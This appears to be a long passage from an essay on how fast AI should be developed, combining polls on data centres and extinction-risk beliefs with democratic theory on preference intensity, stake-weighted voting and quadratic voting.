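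Questions about data centres come closer to measuring what people would tolerate. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of people who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules. Only 29% of the same group would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one. So even in a group that leans towards speed, support drops by nearly half when progress brings a local burden. Among all voters, 63% opposed a nearby data centre and 13% supported one.

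The opponents also feel strongly. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten respondents opposed a data centre in their local area. Strong opponents made up 48% of all respondents, more than those who were in favour or had no opinion combined. Some of that strength comes from worries about electricity bills and water, which people could have about any large factory, so the poll is only indirect evidence of views on the pace of AI development. Still, it makes it harder to argue that the majority is indifferent.

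### Fear of extinction as a long tail

The comparison so far has been between averages of coarse answers, but a few people with very large valuations could outweigh everyone else. On the cautious side, they would mostly be people who think AI is likely to kill everyone.

The best data on how these beliefs vary come from a June 2023 survey of 2,407 adults by the research group Rethink Priorities, reported in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2023). The survey asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would say zero. But the median was 15%, and a long tail of high answers pulled the mean up to 26%.

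If what people would pay for a slower pace rises in proportion to the risk they see, the mean willingness to pay is 26/15, or about 1.7, times the median. Suppose a slowdown is worth $100 to each person for every percentage point of risk they see, and costs everyone $2,000 in lost income and delayed medicine. The median person, who sees a 15% risk, would be $500 worse off ($1,500 − $2,000), so the slowdown loses the vote. The mean net benefit is $600 ($2,600 − $2,000), so it passes a cost-benefit test. If the cost were $1,000, both figures would be positive, but the median person would still choose less of a slowdown than is efficient. In both cases, the people who see a very high risk pull the mean above the median, so a majority vote sets the pace too fast.

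However, willingness to pay can't keep rising in proportion to a person's estimate of the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting for a representative person would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. A person who believed the risk was 26% couldn't pay 2.6 times as much, because that would exceed their yearly consumption. Whether willingness to pay still has a long upper tail depends on how much of the risk a slowdown would remove.

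The table covers five hypothetical people who each consume $40,000 a year and put the risk at 0%, 1%, 15%, 30% and 84%. These risk estimates have the same median and mean as those in the Rethink Priorities survey. The table gives the most each person would pay per year, based on the wellbeing function from Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption.

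| Risk the person believes in | To remove all of the risk | To remove one hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | $2,300 | $24 |
| 15% | $18,900 | $420 |
| 30% | $25,700 | $1,000 |
| 84% | $33,400 | $9,200 |
| Median | $18,900 | $420 |
| Mean | $16,100 | $2,100 |

When the policy would remove the whole risk, the mean is below the median. The most worried people would pay nearly everything they have, but the person in the middle would pay almost as much, and the two people who see little or no risk pull the average down. When the policy would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the mean is five times the median. The most worried person accounts for most of the total, partly because somebody who expects to die soon gives up little by promising money from future years. A minority who are much more worried than everyone else therefore make a majority vote favor too fast a pace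 when the question is whether to slow down slightly, but not necessarily when it is whether to pay for a complete solution.

All of this takes people's stated percentages at face value, and there are good reasons to doubt them. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey with verbal answer options, an estimated 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". Most of them would presumably give a number close to zero, yet the median was 15% when the question asked for a number. In the June 2023 survey itself, 68% said that in their daily lives they worried about AI only a little or not at all. Jamie E and David_Moss warn that people may not understand what their percentages imply and that the question's wording could have a large effect on their answers.

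*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives a similar warning. Many respondents in its surveys gave a probability of extinction, sometimes a high one, even though they didn't see AI as an existential risk. Its preferred measure is the share of people who name AI without prompting when they list possible causes of human extinction. That share, 24%, is close to the 27% in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely.

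Careless answers could account for part of the tail. In three surveys that AI Impacts lists, 6%, 10% and 22% of people agreed that AI was already smarter than humans, when few experts would have agreed. If 10% of the Rethink Priorities respondents had picked a number at random between 0 and 100, the mean among the others would be about 23%, and if 22% had, it would be about 19%. The median would also be lower without the random answers, since most of them would be above 15. Careless answers could therefore explain why the estimates are high, but the estimates would still be skewed without them.

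Stated probabilities also change easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a March 2026 event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% during the event. Of the people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to come and was far more worried than the public, so we can infer little about the public's estimates from theirs. But if one event can shift newcomers that much, the public's beliefs could change considerably after a year of news about AI risk.

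More worry would not necessarily mean more skew. When the median belief is 15%, the mean could be as high as 57.5%, if half of people were at 15% and half at 100%, but when the median is 70%, the mean can't exceed 85%. If most people became very worried, the median voter would be one of them, and the long tail would be the few who saw no danger.

Newer national polls confirm that the fear is widespread but don't show how much it varies from person to person. Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could both say they are concerned, so this figure can't be used to update the 2023 estimates of the mean and median.

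The harm people expect matters as well as its likelihood. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) asked 400 registered voters and about 120 AI researchers to rate likelihood and harm separately for 18 possible risks. Both groups thought existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more harmful if they happened. Voters gave higher ratings than researchers for both likelihood and harm. If the voters who see the highest likelihood also see the greatest harm, valuations will be more skewed than beliefs about likelihood alone. The published comparison is between voters and researchers, so it doesn't show whether the same voters gave the highest ratings for both.

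### Investors, staff and patients

The people with the most to gain from speed, such as investors, are easier to identify. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's stock market listing could value the company at $2 trillion. If a slower pace cut that value by a tenth, its shareholders would lose $200 billion. Spread over 340 million Americans, that is about $590 each. At $10 million per statistical life, the average American would pay that much to lower their own risk of death by about 6 in 100,000.

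The financial stakes are large compared with what a household might pay in an ordinary year, but small compared with the value of avoiding even a modest risk of catastrophe. The loss to shareholders overstates the loss to society, because part of a company's expected profit comes at the expense of its competitors or of workers its products replace. Mean willingness to pay would also count what those competitors and workers would gain from a slowdown.

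These gains are very unevenly spread. In a December 2025 survey by Blue Rose, 28% of Americans said they owned stocks or bonds and 38% said they had a retirement or other investment account. Many voters would gain little or nothing directly from a rise in AI shares. Some people would therefore pay far more than most for faster development, and the median doesn't reflect how much more.

Staff at AI companies may own valuable shares in them, but they don't all want to go faster. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Axios, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is broader than extinction and has no ten-year limit. An employee who stood to gain $1 million from a faster pace and valued their own safety at $10 million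 per life would refuse the gain if they thought the extra speed raised their risk of death by more than 10 percentage points. With a value of life of $50 million, which is plausible for somebody rich, the threshold would be 2 points. Some of the people with the most money at stake could therefore belong to the cautious tail.

Researchers in general are less cautious than the public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These researchers were more likely than voters to want the pace of AI development maintained or accelerated. But only a small fraction of the 8,000 people the team invited responded, so their answers may not represent the profession.

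Patients may have the strongest claim. Suppose faster AI development would bring a treatment early enough to raise one patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that is worth $1 million, more than most patients could pay. If one person in 1,000 were in this position, the benefit would average $1,000 per person across the population. A 1-in-10,000 increase in everyone's risk of death would cancel it out. The median voter isn't waiting for such a treatment, so these patients' interests would have little effect on a vote on pace unless other people voted with them in mind.

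Many people see the medical promise of AI and still want it to slow down. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of adults expect AI to help medical research, and Pew found that 63% think it is advancing too quickly. If both figures are right, at least a fifth of adults hold both opinions. Neither survey reports the answers of seriously ill patients separately, so we can't tell from them how much these patients would pay for faster development.

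It would be hard to tell from an ordinary poll which side cares more. In a survey of 1,000 people, the 2% who told Pew that AI is advancing too slowly would be 20 respondents, too few for a reliable estimate of their average willingness to pay. The survey would include even fewer major investors. No published poll has measured how much people who want faster AI would give up to get it.

### Which way the values are skewed

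Where surveys allow a comparison, the cautious side seems to care at least as much per person. Its members choose stronger words, and they attach more importance to keeping AI under control than people in general attach to innovation. Almost everyone ranks AI low among issues, so the rankings don't show which side cares more. Estimates of extinction risk suggest that the cautious side has a long tail of people who care very strongly, at least about small slowdowns, but the numbers behind this are old and unreliable. The fast side has a tail of investors and patients, which surveys have barely measured.

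A few people with a very high willingness to pay could change the result. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 640 would each pay $100 a year for a slower pace, 349 would each pay $100 a year to prevent it, and one large shareholder would pay far more to prevent it. The total turns against the slowdown if the shareholder would pay more than $29,100 a year. AP-NORC's sample of 2,140 would probably contain about two such shareholders, and their answers would look the same as those of anyone else who likes today's pace. But if four of the 640 were as worried as the most worried person in the table and would each pay $9,200 a year, the shareholder would have to pay about $65,500 a year to change the result.

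The most likely answer on this evidence is that a modest slowdown would pass both the money test and the vote, and that the vote would slow AI by less than the efficient amount. Confidence should be low, because no published study measures the whole distribution of values in money. Such a study would need to include many more investors, AI company staff and seriously ill patients than a random sample would.

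## Whether strength of preference should count

A modest slowdown of AI would probably pass both a majority vote and a test of mean willingness to pay, but the two could give different results for a larger slowdown or a proposal to speed AI up. Someone would then have to decide whether a few people who care a lot should outweigh many who care a little, which political theorists call the intensity problem.

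Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, introduce the problem with two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Three of the four have only mild preferences, but Mr Smith is tired and badly wants to sit and chat. Letting him have his way seems fair and sensible, because the others would hardly mind. The right choice is less obvious when 51% of a country mildly prefers one policy and 49% badly wants another.

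### The debate in democratic theory

The political scientist Robert Dahl took up the problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), which examined James Madison's idea that a constitution should protect minorities from majorities. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill 2022) recounts Dahl's view that intense preferences about the western lands had led to the American Civil War. In a passage that Kendall and Carey quote, Dahl wrote that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care equally might find it "intolerable" when a bare majority cares only slightly and the minority cares a lot.

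Kendall and Carey object that Dahl gives no ethical reason for making an exception to majority rule, only the practical reason that ignoring an intense minority can make a country unstable. Stability is a poor guide to whose interests should count, because it favours people who can cause trouble if they lose, such as investors who could move their money abroad, over patients who are too ill to protest.

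Dahl wrote that "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules," as quoted in Wikisum's *Dahl*, an archived set of student notes on the book. According to the notes, he considered judicial review and the US Senate and found that neither was a solution. The Senate represents every state equally, so it gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they feel strongly.

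Another theorist, Henry Mayo, conceded that it would offend common sense and fair play for a lukewarm majority to overrule a passionate minority of almost the same size. But he called the example artificial and thought that such cases would not arise, except perhaps with permanent or alienated minorities. Kendall and Carey thought that pure majority rule was unstable and discouraged cooperation, but they rejected the view that intense preferences should win "just because they are intense". They compared politics to a trial in which supporters and opponents of a change argue before a jury of people it doesn't affect. Such a jury would be hard to find for the pace of AI development, which could affect everyone.

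### The utilitarian argument

Utilitarians can supply the ethical reason that Kendall and Carey found missing in Dahl. Their argument has three premises:

1. The best pace is the one that gives people the most wellbeing in total.
2. We can compare one person's gain in wellbeing with another person's loss.
3. People who feel strongly about the pace usually have more wellbeing at stake.

Suppose a faster pace would take one unit of wellbeing from each of 60 people and give two units to each of 40 others. Total wellbeing would rise by 20 units, so a utilitarian would want the 60 to accept the faster pace.

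Critics of the first premise say total wellbeing doesn't reflect who gets it. A faster pace might slightly benefit millions of comfortable people and ruin a few thousand who were already badly off. Prioritarians respond by giving more weight to gains and losses for people who are worse off. They still think larger stakes should count for more, so they can accept most of the argument.

People make rough comparisons of wellbeing all the time, and few doubt that losing a child is worse than waiting a year for a better chatbot. The objection is that nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so if a translator and a shareholder both say that a change would be terrible for them, we can't check whether they mean the same thing. Rough comparisons are still enough when one side has far more at stake, but not when the totals are close.

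The third premise is the weakest for AI. Someone may feel strongly because of a false belief or an excitable temperament. Differences in temperament might cancel out across many voters, but differences in belief probably won't, because people who think AI is likely to kill everyone tend to want a slower pace and to want it badly. If they are wrong about the risk, the strength of their preference is poor evidence of how much a slowdown would improve their wellbeing.

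### The case for equal votes

One argument for equal votes is that citizens have equal standing. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* notes that many political theorists regard giving each person's opinion equal weight as the defining feature of democracy. If the government gave a shareholder ten votes and her neighbour one, the neighbour could reasonably complain of being treated as less important.

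Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, reply that equal votes can themselves be disrespectful. If a whole country voted on whether one town should have a data centre, people who would never see it could outvote those who would live beside it. A defender of equal votes can answer that unequal votes require officials to rank citizens by how much they have at stake, which could humiliate those near the bottom. Brighouse and Fleurbaey take a similar worry seriously when they reject ranking ordinary adults by moral competence.

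Equal votes also give nobody a reason to exaggerate how much they care. One reply is that people can prove how much they care by giving something up. Hill models an election with three voters, two who prefer one policy and one who prefers the other. Getting the preferred policy is worth 1 to a voter who cares mildly and more than 2 to one who cares intensely, so one intense voter can have more at stake than two mild ones combined.

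The candidates in Hill's model know which policy each voter prefers but not how strongly. Voters can show that they care by campaigning or donating, and candidates sometimes respond by adopting the minority's policy. When the minority cares enough, this can make the three voters better off in total, although the majority loses. But the same action reduces some people's wellbeing more than others'. A $1,000 donation means little to a rich investor, and a day at a protest may be impossible for a seriously ill patient.

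Counting strength of preference could also encourage fanaticism, since people would have a reason to become angrier and less willing to compromise if stronger feelings brought more power. But some strong feelings are justified, and ignoring them altogether would be a mistake too. Someone who has good evidence that an AI system is dangerous ought to be alarmed. Under equal voting, she can still win votes for her side by persuading others. Persuasion works less well when the majority understands the danger to a minority but benefits from ignoring it. In that case, the minority's complaint rests on what it stands to lose rather than on how strongly it feels.

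### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey build their theory on that difference. They argue that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, which include everything that makes a human life go well, not just money. Strong feelings alone do not entitle anyone to more power. Someone outraged by a neighbour's religion gets no say in it, because only the neighbour's life would change.

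The principle gives everyone the same vote when everyone has the same stake, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think is roughly true of national elections. They also see signs of the principle in the way towns decide local questions without asking the rest of the country and shareholders vote in proportion to their shares.

To see how weighted voting would work, write I(i, x) for how well person i's life would go under policy x. In a vote between x and y, give each person a weight of

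w(i) = |f(I(i, x)) − f(I(i, y))|.

If f leaves its input unchanged, the weight is the amount of wellbeing the person would gain or lose. If f rises more slowly at higher levels of wellbeing, people who are badly off get extra weight, as a prioritarian would want.

Suppose everyone votes for whichever policy is better for them. The weighted votes for x then equal the total gain of those better off under x, and the weighted votes for y equal the total loss of those worse off under x. So x wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses, which means the weighted vote always picks the policy with the higher total. This is the utilitarian choice if f leaves wellbeing unchanged.

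Weighted votes also avoid cycles. Earlier, three committee members' votes on the pace of AI formed a cycle in which fast beat moderate, moderate beat slow, and slow beat fast. The table gives made-up levels of wellbeing for the same three members.

| Member | Slow | Moderate | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 4 |

With weights, slow beats moderate by 6 to 3, moderate beats fast by 4 to 3, and slow beats fast by 6 to 2. The order matches the totals, so there is no cycle. Each member needs a different weight for each pair of policies. The first member's weight, for example, is 6 for slow versus moderate but only 2 for moderate versus fast.

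A government may still need a vote when it knows roughly how much a decision matters to each person because, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out, we often know this without knowing which option the person would prefer. An official might know that a factory closure matters most to the workers there, but not whether they would rather keep their jobs or take a payment and leave.

Rough weights can still give the right answer. If every weight is within a factor of two of the true stake, the better policy is sure to win whenever its supporters have more than four times as much at stake as its opponents. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large electorate, but systematic errors don't, and every interest group would have a reason to lobby for a larger weight.

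Ordinary elections may already give some weight to stakes, because people with little to lose can choose not to vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey imagine a minority of 40% with a lot at stake and a majority of 60% with little. If more than a third of the majority doesn't vote and all of the minority does, the minority wins. But turnout also depends on age and habit, so this correction is unreliable.

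Supporters of weighted votes disagree about how to set the weights. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method and defend a different rule based on personal autonomy.

### Who has the most at stake in the pace of AI

People may have unequal stakes even in survival. Carey (1972), in *Majority Rule Revisited*, gives the example of five shipwrecked men on a raft who must choose whether to sail north or south. One is 75 and in poor health, and another is 21. Carey asks whether the younger man's vote should count for more, since he has more years to lose, and whether a 12-year-old's should count for even more. He concludes that majority rule is easiest to defend when a decision affects everyone equally, which real policies seldom do.

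A student with 60 years left to live has six times the stake in survival of a retiree with ten if stakes are measured in expected years of life, but the same stake if they are measured in lives. The choice between these measures is a moral one. It seems worse to die at 20 than at 80, which favours counting years, but older people can value their remaining time very highly, which favours counting lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

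The other effects of AI are more unequal. Suppose a faster pace carries a 1% risk of killing everyone and, through better medicine, adds 0.2 years to most people's lives. Suppose also that a translator loses her job, which is as bad for her as losing a year of life, and a dying patient gains a 10% chance of living 30 more years. The table gives their stakes in years of life so that money doesn't affect the weights.

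| Person | Years left | Effect of the risk | Effect of medicine | Effect of losing work | Net stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 60 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Translator | 40 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Teacher | 40 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Retiree | 10 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Patient | 1 | 0.0 | +3.0 | 0 | +3.0 |

The faster pace loses an ordinary vote by three to two. With votes weighted by stakes, it wins by 3.1 to 1.8, mostly because of the patient. The faster pace would lose the weighted vote too if the risk were above about 1.9%. The weights therefore depend on the size of the risk, which is what people mainly disagree about.

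A government that weighted votes by people's stakes would have to set the weights using a single estimate of the risk. Someone who thought the true figure was 84% could vote on that belief, but wouldn't get a larger vote because of it. Under the money test, by contrast, the few people who see a very high risk of extinction can pull mean willingness to pay far above the median.

The principle would also give people in other countries a say in how fast American companies develop AI, because they could lose just as much in an AI catastrophe as Americans. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this kind of conclusion. They think some form of world government is needed because many decisions have worldwide effects.

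### An investor, a patient and a person who refuses

Suppose an investor would gain $2 billion from a faster pace, enough to raise her yearly spending from $40 million to $80 million. Measured by willingness to pay, she could outweigh ten million people who would each pay $199 to prevent it. But if each doubling of spending adds the same amount of wellbeing, she gains only as much wellbeing as someone whose yearly spending rises from $40,000 to $80,000. Under Jones's wellbeing function, in which extra money loses its value faster, she gains only as much as someone spending $40,000 a year would from an extra $20 a year.

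If her investment pays for products that help millions of people, those benefits should count toward those people's stakes rather than hers. Her strong preference doesn't entitle her to speak for them, so the principle of stakes would give her vote roughly ordinary weight.

Suppose a patient will die soon unless faster AI development brings a cure, and would then live another 30 years. His stake is enormous when measured in wellbeing, but he has only one vote in an ordinary election, and if he is poor, he may be willing to pay only a few hundred dollars. Other people's small stakes can still add up to more than his. Suppose he is the only such patient among 1,000 people, and the others have an average of 40 years left. A faster pace would lose more expected years of life than it saved if it added more than about a 1 in 1,300 chance that AI would kill everyone.

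Some philosophers object to adding up small claims in this way. They would compare the patient with one other person at a time. The patient is sure to die under the slower pace, while each other person faces only a tiny extra risk under the faster one, so the patient's claim is the strongest however many other people there are. But if the catastrophe happens, each victim loses as much as the patient would have. It is hard to see why their deaths should matter less because they were unlikely beforehand.

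The third person refuses to let anyone expose her to a risk of death from AI, however small the risk or large the payment. Her willingness to accept is infinite, so if she has a right to the slower pace, she alone can block the faster one in the money test. If she has no such right, her preference counts only up to the amount she can afford to pay for the slower pace.

Her expected loss of life is finite and doesn't depend on her wealth. With 40 years left and a risk of 1 in 10,000, she would lose about a day and a half of life on average, plus whatever distress the risk causes her. A utilitarian would add both to the total. She takes similar risks whenever she drives, but she can answer that she chooses to drive. She objects to other people gambling with her life without asking her, and the total can't account for that objection.

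### Risk without consent

If a person has a right not to be put at risk, it may not matter how much other people would gain. We already think this way about some harms. A majority is not entitled to vote to have someone beaten up, even if many people would enjoy it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey explain such rights by the stakes people have in a decision. What happens to a person's body is mainly her concern, so she should have the power to decide it. But everyone else also has a stake in the pace of AI, so this reasoning doesn't give her a veto over it. Someone who thinks rights are more basic than stakes will find this explanation of rights inadequate.

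But a right against every imposed risk would be too strong, because it would forbid driving near pedestrians and flying planes over houses. A more plausible version would forbid only large risks, or risks that benefit some people at the expense of others. Drivers put each other at risk, but most also benefit from being allowed to drive. AI development fits this pattern less well, because a farmer who never uses AI would face the same risk of extinction as an AI company's shareholders but receive much less of the profit.

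The usual reply is that slowing down would also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and ageing, and he compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who would otherwise die. Even if AI could prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

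One of Bostrom's simpler models compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. For someone with 40 years left who would gain another 20, launching it raises expected lifespan as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 33%. With the same gain, the limit is 80% for someone with five years left and 25% for someone with 60. This is why Bostrom thinks that people who are old or ill should generally want AI sooner. He acknowledges that the real limits would be lower for most people, since few would accept an even chance of death to double their remaining years. When he allows for waiting while safety improves, the best course in his models is often to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

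Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. A commenter on the forum LessWrong complains that the calculation in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes away almost all of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom himself says his analysis does not imply a particular policy.

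The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient can agree to an operation, but faster AI would be like operating on everyone at once, including healthy people who had refused. Someone who thinks killing people is worse than letting them die would see another difference, because a company whose AI system kills people has helped to cause their deaths, whereas people who die of cancer during a slowdown are killed by the disease.

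When a government enforces the slowdown, that difference is smaller than it looks. A law that stops a laboratory from finding a cure is more like blocking an ambulance already on its way than refusing to pay for one. But a patient's right to seek treatment doesn't normally include a right to endanger strangers, so the neighbours could object if the cure required an experiment that might blow up the neighbourhood.

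It seems reasonable to say that people have a right not to face a large risk of death for other people's benefit, however large the total benefit. Such a right would rule out some fast paces. It wouldn't be enough to choose among the rest, because each of them exposes somebody to a small risk of dying, either from AI or from a disease that AI might have cured. We would still need a vote, a comparison of stakes or some mixture of the two to make that choice.

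### Mistaken preferences and people not yet born

People can want the wrong pace because they are mistaken about AI. One response is to count what they would want if they were well informed. But someone would have to decide what informed people would want, and that person would in effect choose the pace. Another is to give experts extra votes, as the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed for educated people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because knowing how a technology works doesn't give anyone the right to speak for other people's interests. They would let experts influence the result by persuading voters. If people still hold different but reasonable beliefs after hearing the evidence, Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with letting them vote on those beliefs.

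People who are not yet born can't vote or pay, so their interests count only if people alive today choose to consider them. If humanity survived for another thousand years with 100 million births a year, 100 billion more people would live, about 12 times as many as are alive now. Most of them would hardly notice whether advanced AI had arrived a year earlier or later, but extinction would prevent all of their lives, so counting them would strongly favour caution. Bostrom cites his own work from 2003, which found that even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made extinction less likely.

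Whether to count future generations depends on the value of creating people, which philosophers dispute. Some think a good life is worth adding to the world, so preventing billions of them would be a huge loss. Others think someone who never exists can't lose anything. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people alive now, which is one reason it is so favourable to speed.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that everyone's interests deserve representation in proportion to their stakes, including those of people who can't represent themselves. Children could have trustees who vote for them, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that parents are especially good judges of their children's long-term political interests. They would rather trust the electorate as a whole to look after both children and future generations. A voter who took that duty seriously might support slower AI development even if faster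 development would be better for her.

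## Quadratic voting and other rules that count strength of preference

A rule that counts strength of preference has to measure how much people care and discourage them from exaggerating. The best-known proposal is quadratic voting. People can buy as many votes as they like, and the total cost is the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100.

### How quadratic voting works

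Suppose winning is worth u dollars to someone, and they believe that each vote they buy raises their side's chance of winning by p. If they buy v votes, their expected net gain is

puv − v².

One more vote is worth pu to them, and its cost rises with the number they already have, at a rate of 2v. They stop buying when the two are equal, which gives

v = pu/2.

Someone with twice as much at stake therefore buys twice as many votes. If p is the same for everyone, each side's votes are proportional to its total willingness to pay, and the side with the higher total wins.

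We can apply this to the five people with ideal paces of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12, who chose a pace of 2 over a pace of 4 in an ordinary vote. For the table, we assume that each vote bought changes the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and that people can buy fractions of a vote.

| Ideal pace | Value of moving from 2 to 4 | Votes (minus means against) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$8 | −0.4 | $0.16 |
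| 2 | −$4 | −0.2 | $0.04 |
| 2 | −$4 | −0.2 | $0.04 |
| 3 | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| 12 | +$36 | +1.8 | $3.24 |
| Total | +$20 | +1.0 | $3.48 |

The faster pace now wins by 1.8 votes to 0.8. The person at 1 would not gain by exaggerating, because buying a whole vote instead of 0.4 would cost another $0.84 and improve their chances by an amount worth only $0.48.

This works only if the price is the square of the number of votes bought. If v votes cost v³, people would buy votes in proportion to the square root of what they had at stake. The three slower people would then have 2.8, 2 and 2 votes for every 6 held by the person at 12, and the slower pace would win again. If every vote cost the same, the person with the most at stake could keep buying long after everyone else had stopped. Lalley and Weyl (2018) explain in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price makes the cost of the next vote rise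 linearly with the number already bought.

A similar rule can choose an amount. Economists were using quadratic prices for public goods long before Weyl applied them to votes between two options, and Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a procedure that approaches the best amount in steps. In a simple version, each person can push the pace up or down by paying the square of their push. The five people's pushes are then proportional to their marginal values, so the pace rises from 2 and stops at the efficient pace of 4, where those values add up to zero.

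### What Lalley and Weyl proved

The weak step in the derivation is the assumption that p is the same for everyone. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, show that it is false, but that in a large electorate the differences hardly matter. As the number of voters grows, the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks to zero as a share of the value at stake. Their proof has several conditions:

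- The vote is between two options.
- Each person knows what winning is worth to them but not what it is worth to anyone else. The values are independent draws from one distribution, which everybody knows.
- There is a limit to how large a value can be, and values close to the limit do occur.
- When the vote is very close, the outcome shifts gradually from one option to the other, as it might if a near-tie led to a recount or a compromise.

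If the average value is zero, so that neither side is favoured, people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their values. The case is harder when one side is the clear favourite. If most of the value lies with a slower pace and everyone expects it to win, each voter sees little chance of affecting the result and buys very few votes. But if everyone buys too few, a single rich opponent could buy enough votes to win.

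Lalley and Weyl find that the favourites buy just enough votes in total to deter almost all such people. Only an extremist, their term for someone at the far end of the distribution, would still find it worthwhile to reverse the result alone. The probability that an electorate contains an extremist is roughly inversely proportional to the electorate's size, so it is tiny in a large country.

The purchases involved can be tiny, though, and few people would calculate them so precisely. Suppose the largest opponent of a slowdown stands to lose $2 billion. They would spend up to that much, which buys about 45,000 votes, so the slower side would be safe with a lead of 45,000. In an electorate of 100 million, that lead is less than a two-thousandth of a vote per person, which would cost each person far less than a cent.

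Voting from habit would protect the majority better. If 100 million people each bought a single $1 vote, and divided as in the AP-NORC poll, the slower side would lead by 29 million votes. One person would have to pay about $841 trillion to overturn that. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, similarly finds that an extremist is less likely to win when people overestimate their influence or enjoy expressing an opinion, because they buy more votes than is optimal in theory. But if everybody buys one vote from habit, strength of preference has no effect on the result, just as in an ordinary election.

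It is also unrealistic to assume that voters know the distribution of values, since no one has measured it for the pace of AI development. Weyl finds that when voters are unsure of the distribution, people on the weaker side tend to buy too many votes. Their own opinion is weak evidence that others agree with them, so they expect a closer race than people on the stronger side do. In his examples, quadratic voting loses at most 5% of the value at stake as a result. In one based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, it loses 4%, while an ordinary vote loses 47%.

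When values are instead spread symmetrically around an uncertain centre, an ordinary vote is fully efficient, as expected from Bowen's result, while quadratic voting loses up to 2.2% in Weyl's bell-curve examples. The case for quadratic voting on AI therefore depends on the values being skewed. Weyl's results are also approximations, not full proofs, and he is about 75% confident in some of them.

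### Paying with money or with credits

If people pay for votes with money, quadratic voting follows willingness to pay, including its bias towards the rich. For example, an investor might gain $2 billion from a faster pace, while ten million people would each pay $199 to prevent it. If each vote has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the result, the investor buys 1,000 votes for $1 million and wins, because the ten million buy only 995 votes between them. In Weyl's version of the rule, the other voters share the investor's payment and get about ten cents each.

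The usual reply is to replace the money with credits that have no other use. Everyone gets the same budget, say 100 credits, to spend on votes across several issues. If a person's stakes in the issues are u(1), u(2) and so on, and each vote is equally likely to matter on every issue, their best choice on issue k is

v(k) = 10 × u(k) / √(u(1)² + u(2)² + … + u(m)²).

With a budget of 100 credits, a person with stakes of 80 in the pace of AI and 60 in health care buys eight votes on the first and six on the second, for 64 and 36 credits. A person with the same budget and stakes of 8 and 6 buys the same votes, so the credits they spend don't reflect that the first person has ten times as much at stake.

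Lalley and Weyl's theorem covers a single vote with payments in money, so it doesn't apply to credits. Credits cut off both tails of the distribution. Nobody can cast more than ten votes on the pace of AI, whether they are an investor with $2 billion at stake or someone who believes that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. A seriously ill patient is also limited to ten votes, but a patient with no money has as many credits as the investor.

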